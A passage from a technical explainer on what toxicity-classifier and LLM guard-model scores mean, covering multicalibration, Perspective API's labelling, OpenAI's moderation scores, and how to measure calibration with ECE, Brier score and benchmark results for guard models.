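is enough, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this figure. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45, and a smallest group one quarter the size multiplies it by 8. These are worst-case guarantees, so a site may manage with less, but small dialect groups will be the expensive ones. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless the list has a structure that allows a shortcut.

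*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to language models by grouping prompts and answers. Its motivating example is a confidence score that is too low for questions about state capitals and too high for academic citations in functional analysis, yet calibrated on average. Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four question-answering benchmarks, this reduced the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. The error also fell when they applied the method to detecting unsafe responses in the BeaverTails dataset. The method only requires the written reasoning to be statistically related to the errors in the scores, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

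### Scores that an auditor cannot refute

Dwork and colleagues approach the same problem from the auditor's side. An auditor receives a comment with a label, and the label comes from one of two sources. Either it is the real one, or a computer has drawn it at random using the score as the probability of a yes. If the auditor can't tell which source is in use, the scores are a good model of the labels as far as that auditor is concerned. The formal condition, *outcome indistinguishability*, covers a whole class of auditing procedures. For each procedure A in the class,

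|P(A accepts a real pair) − P(A accepts a simulated pair)| ≤ ε

where a pair is a comment with its label, and ε is a small permitted difference.

Among the 2,000 comments that scored 0.6, an auditor who accepts every pair with a positive label will accept 60% of both the real and the simulated pairs, and so will detect no difference. An auditor who accepts only positive labels on comments in dialect A will accept 15% of the real pairs (0.5 × 0.3) but 30% of the simulated ones (0.5 × 0.6), so the scores fail for any ε below 0.15.

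Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for an auditor, who may see only the comments and labels, see the scores as well, query the classifier on any other text, or read its code. They prove that the condition with visible scores is essentially equivalent to multicalibration for a matching list of groups. Auditors who can query the classifier can run much stronger tests. Under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem, some of these tests are too hard for any simple classifier to pass. Dwork and colleagues use this result to argue that auditors should at least be able to query the systems they inspect, rather than receive only a file of past scores.

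Scores can pass an audit without being the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which half of all individuals are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. A score of 0.5 for everyone then passes every feasible test, though each person's true probability is 0 or 1. Policy violations could be like this. The editor gives a firm yes or no for each comment, but 0.5 may still be the best score anyone can produce from the text.

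### What remains a choice

Neither approach determines which groups to use. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups for which calibration is itself a requirement, such as high-risk topics, from groups that are useful only for improving the scores. Data can help identify the useful groups, but people must decide which groups are owed an accurate score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would include every group that a simple enough rule can identify from the available data. This covers far more groups than anyone would think to name, but it can't cover a dialect that can't be recognised from the data. If a site uses another classifier to detect the dialect, that classifier's mistakes will affect which texts are in the group.

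*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when many predictions are made at once, though they can't solve it for one individual. The ideal would be calibration under every possible division of the data, but this is unattainable, and the paper points out that nobody could even verify it with finite data.

Multicalibration also doesn't correct errors in the labels. If reviewers misread dialect A and find violations in 300 of 1,000 comments when a better-informed reviewer would find 100, multicalibration will set the scores to 0.3 instead of 0.1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method doesn't address unfair data.

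Even with good labels and a long list of groups, a score still depends on the information used to produce it. Suppose 1,000 comments score 0.8 on their wording alone, and 800 of them break the rules. If the site also looks at which article each comment appeared under, it might score 750 of them at 1 and 250 at 0.2. Those scores would also be calibrated if all of the 750 and 50 of the 250 broke the rules, which gives the same total of 800. Dawid shows that, in general, valid scores based on more information vary around the cruder ones and average out to them. The remark about the mayor could therefore move from 0.8 to 0.2 without either score being miscalibrated. Dawid recommends using the more detailed information where it is available, but warns that the more detail a forecaster uses, the harder it is to make the forecasts valid.

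## How the number is produced

A classifier's score depends on how the final number is calculated, which texts and labels the developer trained the classifier on, and any adjustments made afterwards. These determine what information the score uses and what quantity it estimates. Changing any of them can move a score from 0.3 to 0.8, even when the comment and its readers stay the same.

### What training pushes the score towards

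A toxicity classifier first computes a raw number z, which can be any size, and then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model so that s moves closer to the labels. The usual measure of the remaining error is *log loss*, which is −log s for a comment with a toxic label and −log(1 − s) for any other comment. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. For example, a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the label is toxic and 2.30 if it isn't.

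Now take a group of training comments that the classifier can't tell apart, so that they all get the same score. If a fraction q of them have the toxic label, their average loss is

L(s) = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

and its slope is

dL/ds = −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s) = (s − q) / (s(1 − s))

The denominator is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as s rises towards q, increases beyond it, and is smallest at s = q. With q = 0.7, for example, the average loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9. Training pushes the score towards the share of positive labels among similar comments in the training set.

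The labels determine what that share means. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, a developer can use 0.6 as its label. Setting q = 0.6 in the formula gives the loss −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s), and training pushes the score towards the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If the developer uses the majority vote instead, the label is 1, and training pushes the score towards the share of comments that most raters called toxic. For a group of similar comments, each called toxic by six of ten raters, the first method pushes the score towards 0.6 and the second towards 1.

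With other losses, the best score may not be q. If the developer minimises the absolute difference between score and label, the average loss is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. This is linear in s, so when q is above one half, the loss is lowest at s = 1. A group of comments of which 60% are toxic would then get a score of 1. The same thing happens when a developer rewards a model for each correct verdict, because always giving the more likely verdict maximises the average reward.

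### How the training set differs from real traffic

Log loss ties the score to the training set, and developers rarely train on a plain random sample of the texts people will later score. Toxic comments are uncommon on most sites, so a developer may discard harmless ones until both kinds are equally frequent. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic, and the developer keeps all the toxic ones but only 1,000 of the other 9,000. Before this step, 30 in every 100 comments that called a politician a liar were toxic. Afterwards the 30 remain alongside about 8 of the other 70, so training pushes the score towards 30/38, or 0.79. In general, keeping one in k of the harmless comments multiplies the odds by k:

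s / (1 − s) = k × q / (1 − q)

Anyone who knows k can undo the change by dividing the odds by it. Developers seldom publish k.

In *active learning*, a model picks the texts that people label next, usually those it is least sure about. This distorts scores less than discarding texts by label, because the model chooses before anyone knows the labels. But it still distorts them when it changes the proportions of two kinds of text that the classifier can't tell apart. Suppose a small classifier can't distinguish sarcastic praise from sincere praise, and a larger model picks the texts to label. Sarcasm makes up 10% of such comments on the site but 40% of those picked. If raters mark all the sarcasm as toxic and none of the sincere praise, the classifier will give both kinds a score of about 0.4, although the toxic share of such comments on the site is 0.1.

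Developers also add synthetic texts to the training data. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists synthetic examples, active learning, expert annotation and de-identified real-world data among the methods used to build its current moderation model. To reduce bias in an earlier model, OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with demographic groups to create hateful sentences, and with objects such as "black blanket" to create harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these examples improved that model's ranking of hateful content. The share of hateful sentences among them depends only on how many of each kind OpenAI chose to include.

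Jigsaw had a similar problem with Perspective, which gave high scores to harmless comments containing words like "gay" because such words appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing these words and counted them as non-toxic, because Wikipedia's editors had already vetted them, until the toxic share of examples containing each word matched that of the whole dataset. This reduced the unfairly high scores, but it also means Jigsaw chose the share of toxic labels among examples containing those words.

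Over-fitting breaks the link even when the training set is a perfect sample of the traffic. A large model can memorise individual comments. Each comment then forms its own group, with q equal to 0 or 1, and the loss is smallest when the score equals q. Raising the score of a toxic comment from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps raising the score even after the model classifies the comment correctly. New comments that resemble the memorised ones also get scores near 0 or 1, even if raters would disagree about them. Labels that record the rater share offer some protection, because a model that memorises a label of 0.6 still returns 0.6.

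### Perspective, from crowd ratings to closure

Perspective shows how poorly a published explanation can match the number it explains. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment for Jigsaw's first toxicity model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers didn't see the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) also describes panels of ten, but with a scale that ended at "very healthy".

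Jigsaw's later documentation, partly reproduced on the site of the moderation tool ModsysML, describes a simpler task. Between 3 and 10 raters say whether a comment has an attribute such as toxicity, and the label is the fraction who say yes, so six out of ten gives 0.6. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes the labels the same way. The fraction counts every rater equally. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that when Jigsaw released individual ratings for one of its datasets, it suggested that weighting raters by expertise or background could make models more accurate, but left this to future work.

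The raters' question was also broader than Jigsaw's public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions joined the two conditions with "or". A rater could therefore mark harmless swearing as toxic without expecting anyone to leave.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 for ten new languages. The model reads a comment as a sequence of bytes, which helps it handle deliberate misspellings, and its final layer is trained with log loss. It was trained on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the company machine-translated labelled English comments for languages with little forum data, so a score for a Polish comment may be based on raters' judgments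 of an English one. The paper reports how well the model ranks and classifies comments. For English, its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, is 0.977. A model could have that AUC even if every score were twice as high as it should be, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Some of the service's other scores were based on moderators' decisions rather than crowd workers' ratings. The New York Times shared 16 million moderated comments with Jigsaw, which used them to train models including LIKELY_TO_REJECT. A score of 0.8 from that model refers to whether the newspaper's moderators would reject the comment.

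#### Eight out of ten people

If each label is the share of raters who objected to a comment and the loss is log loss, training pushes the raw score towards the share of raters who would object to similar comments. Jigsaw explained its score this way. Its documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question about Detoxify, says that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". The person who replied said that Detoxify's scores are similar, but gave no comparison with human ratings.

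*Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) cites the same example, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. Jigsaw's guidance was less consistent. In ModsysML's copy, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic, but scores between 0.3 and 0.7 belong to comments "about which the model is uncertain". If the score is the share of people who would consider a comment toxic, 0.5 could be a confident prediction that readers would be evenly divided.

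The explanation also omits that Jigsaw passed the raw score through isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, before returning it. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, say that Jigsaw never published the full method. They understood its main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, interpreted the score as a probability of toxicity because of the isotonic regression. That interpretation is correct for texts like those Jigsaw used to fit the curve. Half of those texts were toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Jigsaw's technical documentation from 2017.

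#### Why a 50/50 score is not a rater share

The share of people who object to a comment doesn't depend on what else is on the site. If 3 in 10 subscribers dislike a remark, that remains true after the newspaper deletes every other rude comment. A score normalised to a balanced set instead estimates what share of texts with the same raw score would be toxic if half of all texts were toxic.

The formula for discarded comments shows how large the difference can be. If the raw score equals the rater share and 10% of all verdicts on the site are positive, fitting the curve to single verdicts chosen so that half are positive multiplies the odds of every score by 9. The remark that 3 in 10 subscribers dislike then gets 0.79, and a reader relying on Jigsaw's explanation would conclude that 8 in 10 people object to it. The fitted score matches the rater share only if half of all verdicts on the site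 are positive.

Majority labels in the reference set would change the number again, since a vote exaggerates the pool's leaning.

The formula for discarded comments, used in reverse, converts a balanced score into the share of toxic texts that a site should expect:

| Score normalised to a 50/50 set | If 2% of texts are toxic | If 10% are toxic | If 50% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
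| 0.7 | 5% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 31% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 50% | 90% |

These figures assume that toxic texts get the same spread of scores on the site as in the reference set, and that harmless texts do too. Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the majority verdicts of five trained annotators on tweets to candidates in the 2017 British election. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. The table gives 21% for that score if one tweet in ten is toxic, so the balanced reference set could explain the whole gap. The annotators and the topic also differed from Jigsaw's, though, and may have contributed.

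Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective's output "uncalibrated", while Vidgen and colleagues say that Jigsaw calibrated it. Both can be right, because a score can be calibrated on a reference set without being calibrated on any real collection of comments. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score.

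Much of this will soon be impossible to investigate directly, because Jigsaw is shutting down the service on 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare those scores with new human ratings. But they won't be able to score new texts. They also won't be able to find out which version of the model produced an old score, because Jigsaw retrained its models without publishing a record of the changes.

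### Guard models and the probability of a word

A guard model's score comes from predicting the next word. At each step, a language model computes a raw number, the *logit*, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. To get a safety score, a developer can take the logits at the point where the verdict appears and keep only the two that matter:

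s = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

With logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so a toxicity classifier with z = 1.5 gives the same score.

Keeping only two tokens hides the probability the model gave to the others. If "unsafe" has 41% of the full probability, "safe" has 9%, and the other 50% goes to words that begin a different kind of answer, the result is again 0.82. A guard that has learned a fixed output format will seldom give other words that much probability, but a general-purpose model might. Some software instead reports the full probability of "unsafe", which here would be 0.41.

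Developers normally fine-tune guard models with log loss on the correct next token, so the earlier derivation also applies to them. Training pushes the score towards the share of "unsafe" labels among similar examples in the fine-tuning data. About half of the first Llama Guard's examples were unsafe, and if someone reads a score like 0.82 as an estimate of how often such messages are unsafe, that estimate depends on this proportion.

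#### When the guard reasons first

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which can make the score almost useless as a probability. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one of them, GuardReasoner-VL, with ResponseGuard, a new guard that gives only a score. Both handle images as well as text. ResponseGuard condenses the request, the response and any image into one list of numbers, measures how similar that list is to a few learned examples of "safe" and "harmful", and converts the difference into a score with the squeezing function. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL wrote about 238 tokens and took 10 seconds.

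Na found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which makes it hard to limit false alarms without missing harmful texts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless answers score exactly 1, and an operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless answers, or ten of them. No threshold can separate ten of those 100 answers from the other 90, so the operator would have to ignore nine in ten of the top-scoring answers at random, and would miss nine in ten of the harmful ones among them. In Na's test, the reasoning guard kept only about 10% of its recall (the share of harmful texts it catches) at a false-positive rate of 1%.

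ResponseGuard's scores were spread out and much closer to the observed frequencies. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the guard's confidence and how often it was right, was 4.3%. Dividing all the raw values by a single fitted number, known as a temperature, reduced the error to 1.5%. This adjustment wouldn't separate the reasoning guard's tied scores, because equal scores would stay equal.

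The extreme scores probably have a simple cause. Once the guard has written that an answer gives instructions for a weapon, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow. The number read off at that point is the probability of the verdict given one particular chain of reasoning, c. The probability of the verdict given only the text is an average over all the chains the guard might have written:

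P(unsafe | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(unsafe | text, c)

Na's results also suggest that averaging over several chains, the natural remedy, wouldn't help much here. When Na drew five chains for each item, two chains for the same item led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time for texts and 7.8% for images, so the average would still be close to 0 or 1 for most texts. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the extreme probabilities, since GuardReasoner-VL was trained with it and rewards for correct verdicts favour such probabilities. Na's comparison can't separate these causes, because the two guards differ in their underlying models and training as well as in whether they reason.

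The results don't show that reasoning makes a guard worse at moderation. ResponseGuard's F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, was slightly higher for responses (77.3 to 76.6) but lower for prompts (75.9 to 78.7). Na tested only one family of reasoning guards on one set of benchmarks, and treated the benchmarks' labels as correct when measuring calibration.

Na also used ResponseGuard to check answers while a model was still writing them, scoring the text again after each sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A long answer has many chances to cross the threshold. Whether the guard stops it depends on its highest score, and that maximum isn't calibrated even if each individual score is.

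### Numbers from a prompted judge

A general-purpose model asked to rate a text can produce a number in several ways, and readers cannot tell from "judge score: 0.8" alone which one was used.

The judge may *write the number* as text. Asked how likely a comment is to be toxic, from 0 to 100, it might write "80". The probability that the judge writes "80" is a separate quantity. It might be 0.3, with the rest of the probability on "75", "85" and "90". Unless a developer has trained the judge to match such numbers to labels, its training has not fitted the 80 to any observed frequency. Some developers average the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. If a judge gives 50% to a rating of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the average is 7.7. Averaging gives a finer scale but does not turn the rating into a probability that the comment is toxic.

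With a *rubric*, the judge answers several questions and the score is the total. For example, it might check whether a comment contains an insult, names a target, uses a slur, makes a threat or calls on others to join in. Four yeses out of five give 0.8. The total depends on the list of questions, so splitting "makes a threat" into one question about violence and another about exposing private details can change every comment's score. An explicit death threat with no slur or insult may score lower than a string of abuse. A rubric total is more like a severity scale than a probability, and it can become a probability only if someone counts how often texts with each total have the event in question.

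The third method is a *vote over repeated runs*. If the judge outputs "unsafe" in eight of ten runs, 0.8 estimates the probability that it will do so on another run. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true probability could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. If the judge outputs a one-word verdict without reasoning first, the vote repeats information already in the logits. At a temperature of 1, the share of "unsafe" verdicts approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows.

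Lowering the temperature makes the more likely word appear in more runs, because the software divides the logits by the temperature before choosing a word. At a temperature of 0.5, the difference of 1.5 between "unsafe" and "safe" in the earlier example becomes 3, and the judge outputs "unsafe" in 95% of runs rather than 82%. Two teams would therefore get different scores from the same model and comment if one reported the vote and the other reported the token probability.

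### What OpenAI says about its moderation scores

In the documentation for its earlier moderation models, OpenAI warned developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. When it released omni-moderation in September 2024, OpenAI said the scores were now calibrated and would more accurately represent the probability that content violates its policies. In making this claim, OpenAI specified an event, a violation of a written policy, but not the population of texts for which the scores are accurate.

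OpenAI's developer document of June 2026 reports one figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, and no calibration results. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and the curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold catches more of the category's texts. The areas range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. They can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because on a given test set they depend only on the order of the scores. If OpenAI halved every score, all thirteen figures would stay the same, though a text that used to score 0.8 would now score 0.4. The figures also depend on how common each category is in the test data, because a model that scores texts at random gets an area roughly equal to the category's share of the data. The lower figure for threatening harassment may partly reflect its rarity.

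The tests date from the model's release and used public data, so they provide little evidence about a particular customer's traffic today. In its current developer guide, OpenAI uses the more cautious word "confidence" and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

According to the same guide, several categories, including harassment and hate, work only for text. If a developer sends an image on its own, the model returns 0 for these categories, whatever the image shows. These zeros are not estimates, and they are not evidence that the images are harmless, because the model doesn't check images for these categories.

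## How to measure calibration against human labels

Developers seldom publish calibration results for texts like a particular customer's, but a customer with a few hundred labelled texts can measure calibration directly. A newspaper that wants to know what its classifier's scores mean for its own comments could proceed like this:

1. Fix the event and the population, for example "our reviewers find a violation" and "all comments that readers submitted in September".
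2. Draw comments at random from that population, including ones the classifier would let through.
3. Have reviewers label the comments without seeing the scores.
4. Sort the comments into bins by score.
5. In each bin, compare the mean score with the observed frequency, the fraction of comments with a positive label.

The newspaper can't use its moderation queue as the sample because the queue holds mostly comments that scored high, so it reveals little about violations that scored low. Reviewers shouldn't see the scores, because a 0.95 next to a comment may lead them to look harder for a violation, and their labels would then depend partly on the score. It also helps to check whether a higher score means more harmful or safer, since in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on guard models, a score of 0.5 or more means "safe".

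Suppose the newspaper labels 1,000 comments, with one reviewer's ruling settling each label, and gets these results:

| Scores | Comments | Mean score | Violations | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 800 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 150 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.7 | 50 | 0.9 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The scores add up to 80 + 75 + 45 = 200, so anyone who treats them as probabilities would expect 200 violations, but the reviewers found 81.

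A *reliability diagram* plots such a table, with the mean score on the horizontal axis, the observed frequency on the vertical axis and one point per bin. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all three lie below it, so the scores are too high in every bin. A good diagram also gives the number of texts in each bin, since a point based on five texts is unreliable.

### ECE, Brier score and log loss

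The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the texts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean score in bin b|

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. For the newspaper, this is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.064 + 0.045 + 0.010, or 0.119.

More than half of that figure comes from the 800 low-scoring comments, where a gap of 0.08 would matter little to a moderator. The 50 top-scoring comments, which the newspaper is most likely to remove, contribute only 0.010. If all 50 were harmless, the ECE would rise only to 0.154, even though removing any of them would be a mistake. If the sample also contained 9,000 harmless birthday greetings that all scored 0, the ECE would fall to 0.012, although the scores of the original comments would be no better calibrated. A newspaper that acts on high scores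 should therefore measure the gap in the upper bins separately. For the 200 comments in the upper two bins, the average gap is 0.275.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score s and its label y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − y)²

If every comment has the mean score of its bin, the newspaper's Brier score is 0.071. Replacing the three scores with the observed frequencies would reduce it to 0.050. The difference of 0.021 is due to miscalibration and equals the weighted average of the squared gaps. The remaining 0.050 arises because comments with the same score have different labels, and only a classifier with better discrimination could reduce it.

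A program that returned 0.081 for every comment would have an ECE of 0 on this sample but a Brier score of 0.074, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.071. The classifier's score looks small mainly because violations are rare. Even a program that returned 0 for every comment would have a Brier score of only 0.081.

Log loss, which developers minimise in training, can also serve as a test. The newspaper's average log loss is 0.262, compared with 0.281 for the program that always returns 0.081 and 0.184 for the corrected scores. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A harmless comment that scores 0.999 has a squared error of about 1 but a log loss of 6.9. If it scored exactly 1, the log loss would be infinite, so software usually lowers such scores slightly before calculating it.

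### Bins and small samples

Bins can have equal width or equal mass, which means that each holds the same number of cases. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins, while *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses equal-mass bins. With equal widths, some bins may be almost empty. Equal-mass bins avoid that but can group high scores with much lower ones when high scores are rare. If the newspaper used ten bins of 100 comments each, its top bin would mix the 50 comments that scored 0.9 with 50 that scored 0.5. The bin would have a mean score of 0.7 and a violation frequency of about 0.45, which would not show that only 70% of the comments scoring 0.9 were violations.

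The newspaper's ECE would still be 0.119 with any other set of bins, because all its scores are too high. When some scores are too high and others too low, the ECE depends on the bins, and wide bins can understate the error because opposite errors cancel. Suppose 50 comments score 0.4 and 30 of them are violations, while another 50 score 0.6 and 20 are violations. In a single bin, the mean score and the frequency of violations are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each score, the gap in each bin is 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

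Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each contains few texts, so chance alone produces gaps. If ten comments score 0.5 and the score is exactly right, there will still often be three or seven violations rather than five. The gap between the score and the observed violation rate averages 0.12 with ten comments and 0.013 with 1,000. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, these chance errors don't cancel between bins, and even perfectly calibrated scores look miscalibrated in small samples.

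A simulation can show how much of an ECE is due to chance. The newspaper keeps its 1,000 scores, randomly draws an artificial label for each comment using its score as the probability of a violation, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that perfectly calibrated scores would produce. For this sample the average would be about 0.013, so chance can't explain the newspaper's ECE of 0.119.

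The estimates for individual bins are less certain. With 50 comments, the 70% frequency in the top bin has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Labelling 300 comments from that bin would reduce this to about 5 points, and the newspaper could do so without labelling thousands of low-scoring comments. Scoring takes little compute, so the newspaper can score the whole month's comments, draw 300 at random from each bin to label, and weight the bins by their shares of all the comments when it calculates the ECE.

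### Confidence in the verdict

Many papers on guard models report an ECE that measures the calibration of the guard's *confidence* in its verdict, not of its probability of "unsafe". They convert each score into a verdict, then compare the confidence, which is the probability the guard gave to that verdict, with the accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the labels. A score of 0.9 means 90% confidence in "unsafe" and a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence in "safe", so texts with these scores go in the same bin.

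For the newspaper, this merges the 800 lowest-scoring comments with the 50 highest-scoring ones. The classifier's verdict is right for 784 of the 800 and 35 of the 50, which is 819 of 850, or 96%. Since its confidence in this bin is 90%, the classifier appears underconfident, even though only 70% of the comments it scored at 0.9 were violations. The middle bin still has a gap of 0.30, and the ECE falls from 0.119 to 0.099. With 250 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring comments and the same violation rates, the errors would cancel completely, and the merged bin would have 90% confidence and 90% accuracy.

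Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measure calibration this way in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. So does *Guarding the Meaning*, and the 4.3% that Na reports for ResponseGuard is the same kind of figure. In their reliability diagrams, a point below the diagonal shows that the guard is overconfident, but not whether it calls harmless texts unsafe or harmful texts safe. *ProbGuard* uses the predicted risk itself, but compares it with targets derived from language models' output distributions rather than with human labels. The Brier score and log loss don't have this ambiguity, because they are the same whether they are calculated from the probability of "unsafe" or of "safe".

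### Nine guard models on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks: seven of prompts, four of responses, and one of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Six models could judge prompts, and all nine could judge responses. The researchers took each score from the probabilities of the verdict tokens and sorted the confidences into 15 equal-width bins.

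No guard was well calibrated on average. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Calibration also varied widely between benchmarks. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on a set of prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models.

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two of the seven sets, contain only harmful prompts (239 and 100 respectively). On sets like these, the observed frequency of harmful prompts is 1 at every score, so any score below 1 counts as an error, and a program that always returned 1 would have a perfect ECE. ECE on these sets mostly reflects how many harmful prompts the guard missed. Llama Guard missed 49.8% of the HarmBench prompts. Its ECE was 68.1%, so it must also have given fairly low scores to the prompts it caught, averaging no more than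 about 0.64.

Leaving out these two sets changes the ranking:

| Guard model | Average ECE, all seven prompt sets | Average ECE, five sets with safe and harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |

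The permissive version of Aegis-Guard ranks first instead of WildGuard, and most of the original Llama Guard's disadvantage disappears. All six guards are still poorly calibrated on the mixed sets.

The guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. The Llama Guard models erred mostly by missing harm. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. Someone using it should therefore be more suspicious of a low score than a high one, unlike with the newspaper's classifier, which overstates the risk.

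On the jailbreak set, ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for responses. WildGuard had the lowest prompt ECE, 34.9%, and an F1 of 92.8%, so a guard can classify prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. But jailbreaks are attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the prompt ECEs probably reflect missed detections again.

Liu and colleagues also divided the responses to jailbreaks by the language model that wrote them. The ECE ranged from 3.0% to 49.4%, and they concluded that the guards' reliability depends on which model wrote the response. That may be true, but each of the ten groups contained only 33 to 69 responses. If 33 responses were spread evenly over the bins that a yes-or-no verdict can reach, a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of roughly 15% from sampling noise alone. This noise is smaller when most confidences fall into one bin, as they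 did for several of these guards, but differences of a few points between the groups still mean little.

### What the corrections achieved

Liu and colleagues then tried three ways of correcting the scores. The first was temperature scaling, which Na used for ResponseGuard. The other two correct for the guard's bias toward one label. Contextual calibration estimates that bias from the guard's output on an empty input, and batch calibration estimates it from the average output on a batch of unlabelled texts.

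The improvements were mostly small. For prompts, the largest reduction in a guard's average ECE was from 22.9% to 20.0%, for Llama Guard 2 with contextual calibration. For responses, the same method reduced the ECE of the defensive Aegis-Guard from 26.1% to 19.0%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 33.3%. The other two methods also worsened MD-Judge's calibration.

Contextual calibration gave WildGuard an almost perfect expected calibration error (ECE) on the two sets of harmful prompts, 0.2% and 0.1%. On OpenAI's dataset, where most of the prompts are safe, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. The correction had pushed the scores towards "unsafe", which is the right label for every prompt in the two harmful sets but for only a minority in OpenAI's.

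The average results make temperature scaling look better than it was, because the researchers fitted the temperature on XSTest, one of the seven prompt sets in the average. The original Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but without XSTest it fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. On WildGuardMix, fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the benchmark's own training data worked much better, reducing the ECE for prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature fitted on XSTest's 450 examples reduced it only to 26.0%.

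### LLaDA-Guard and confident mistakes

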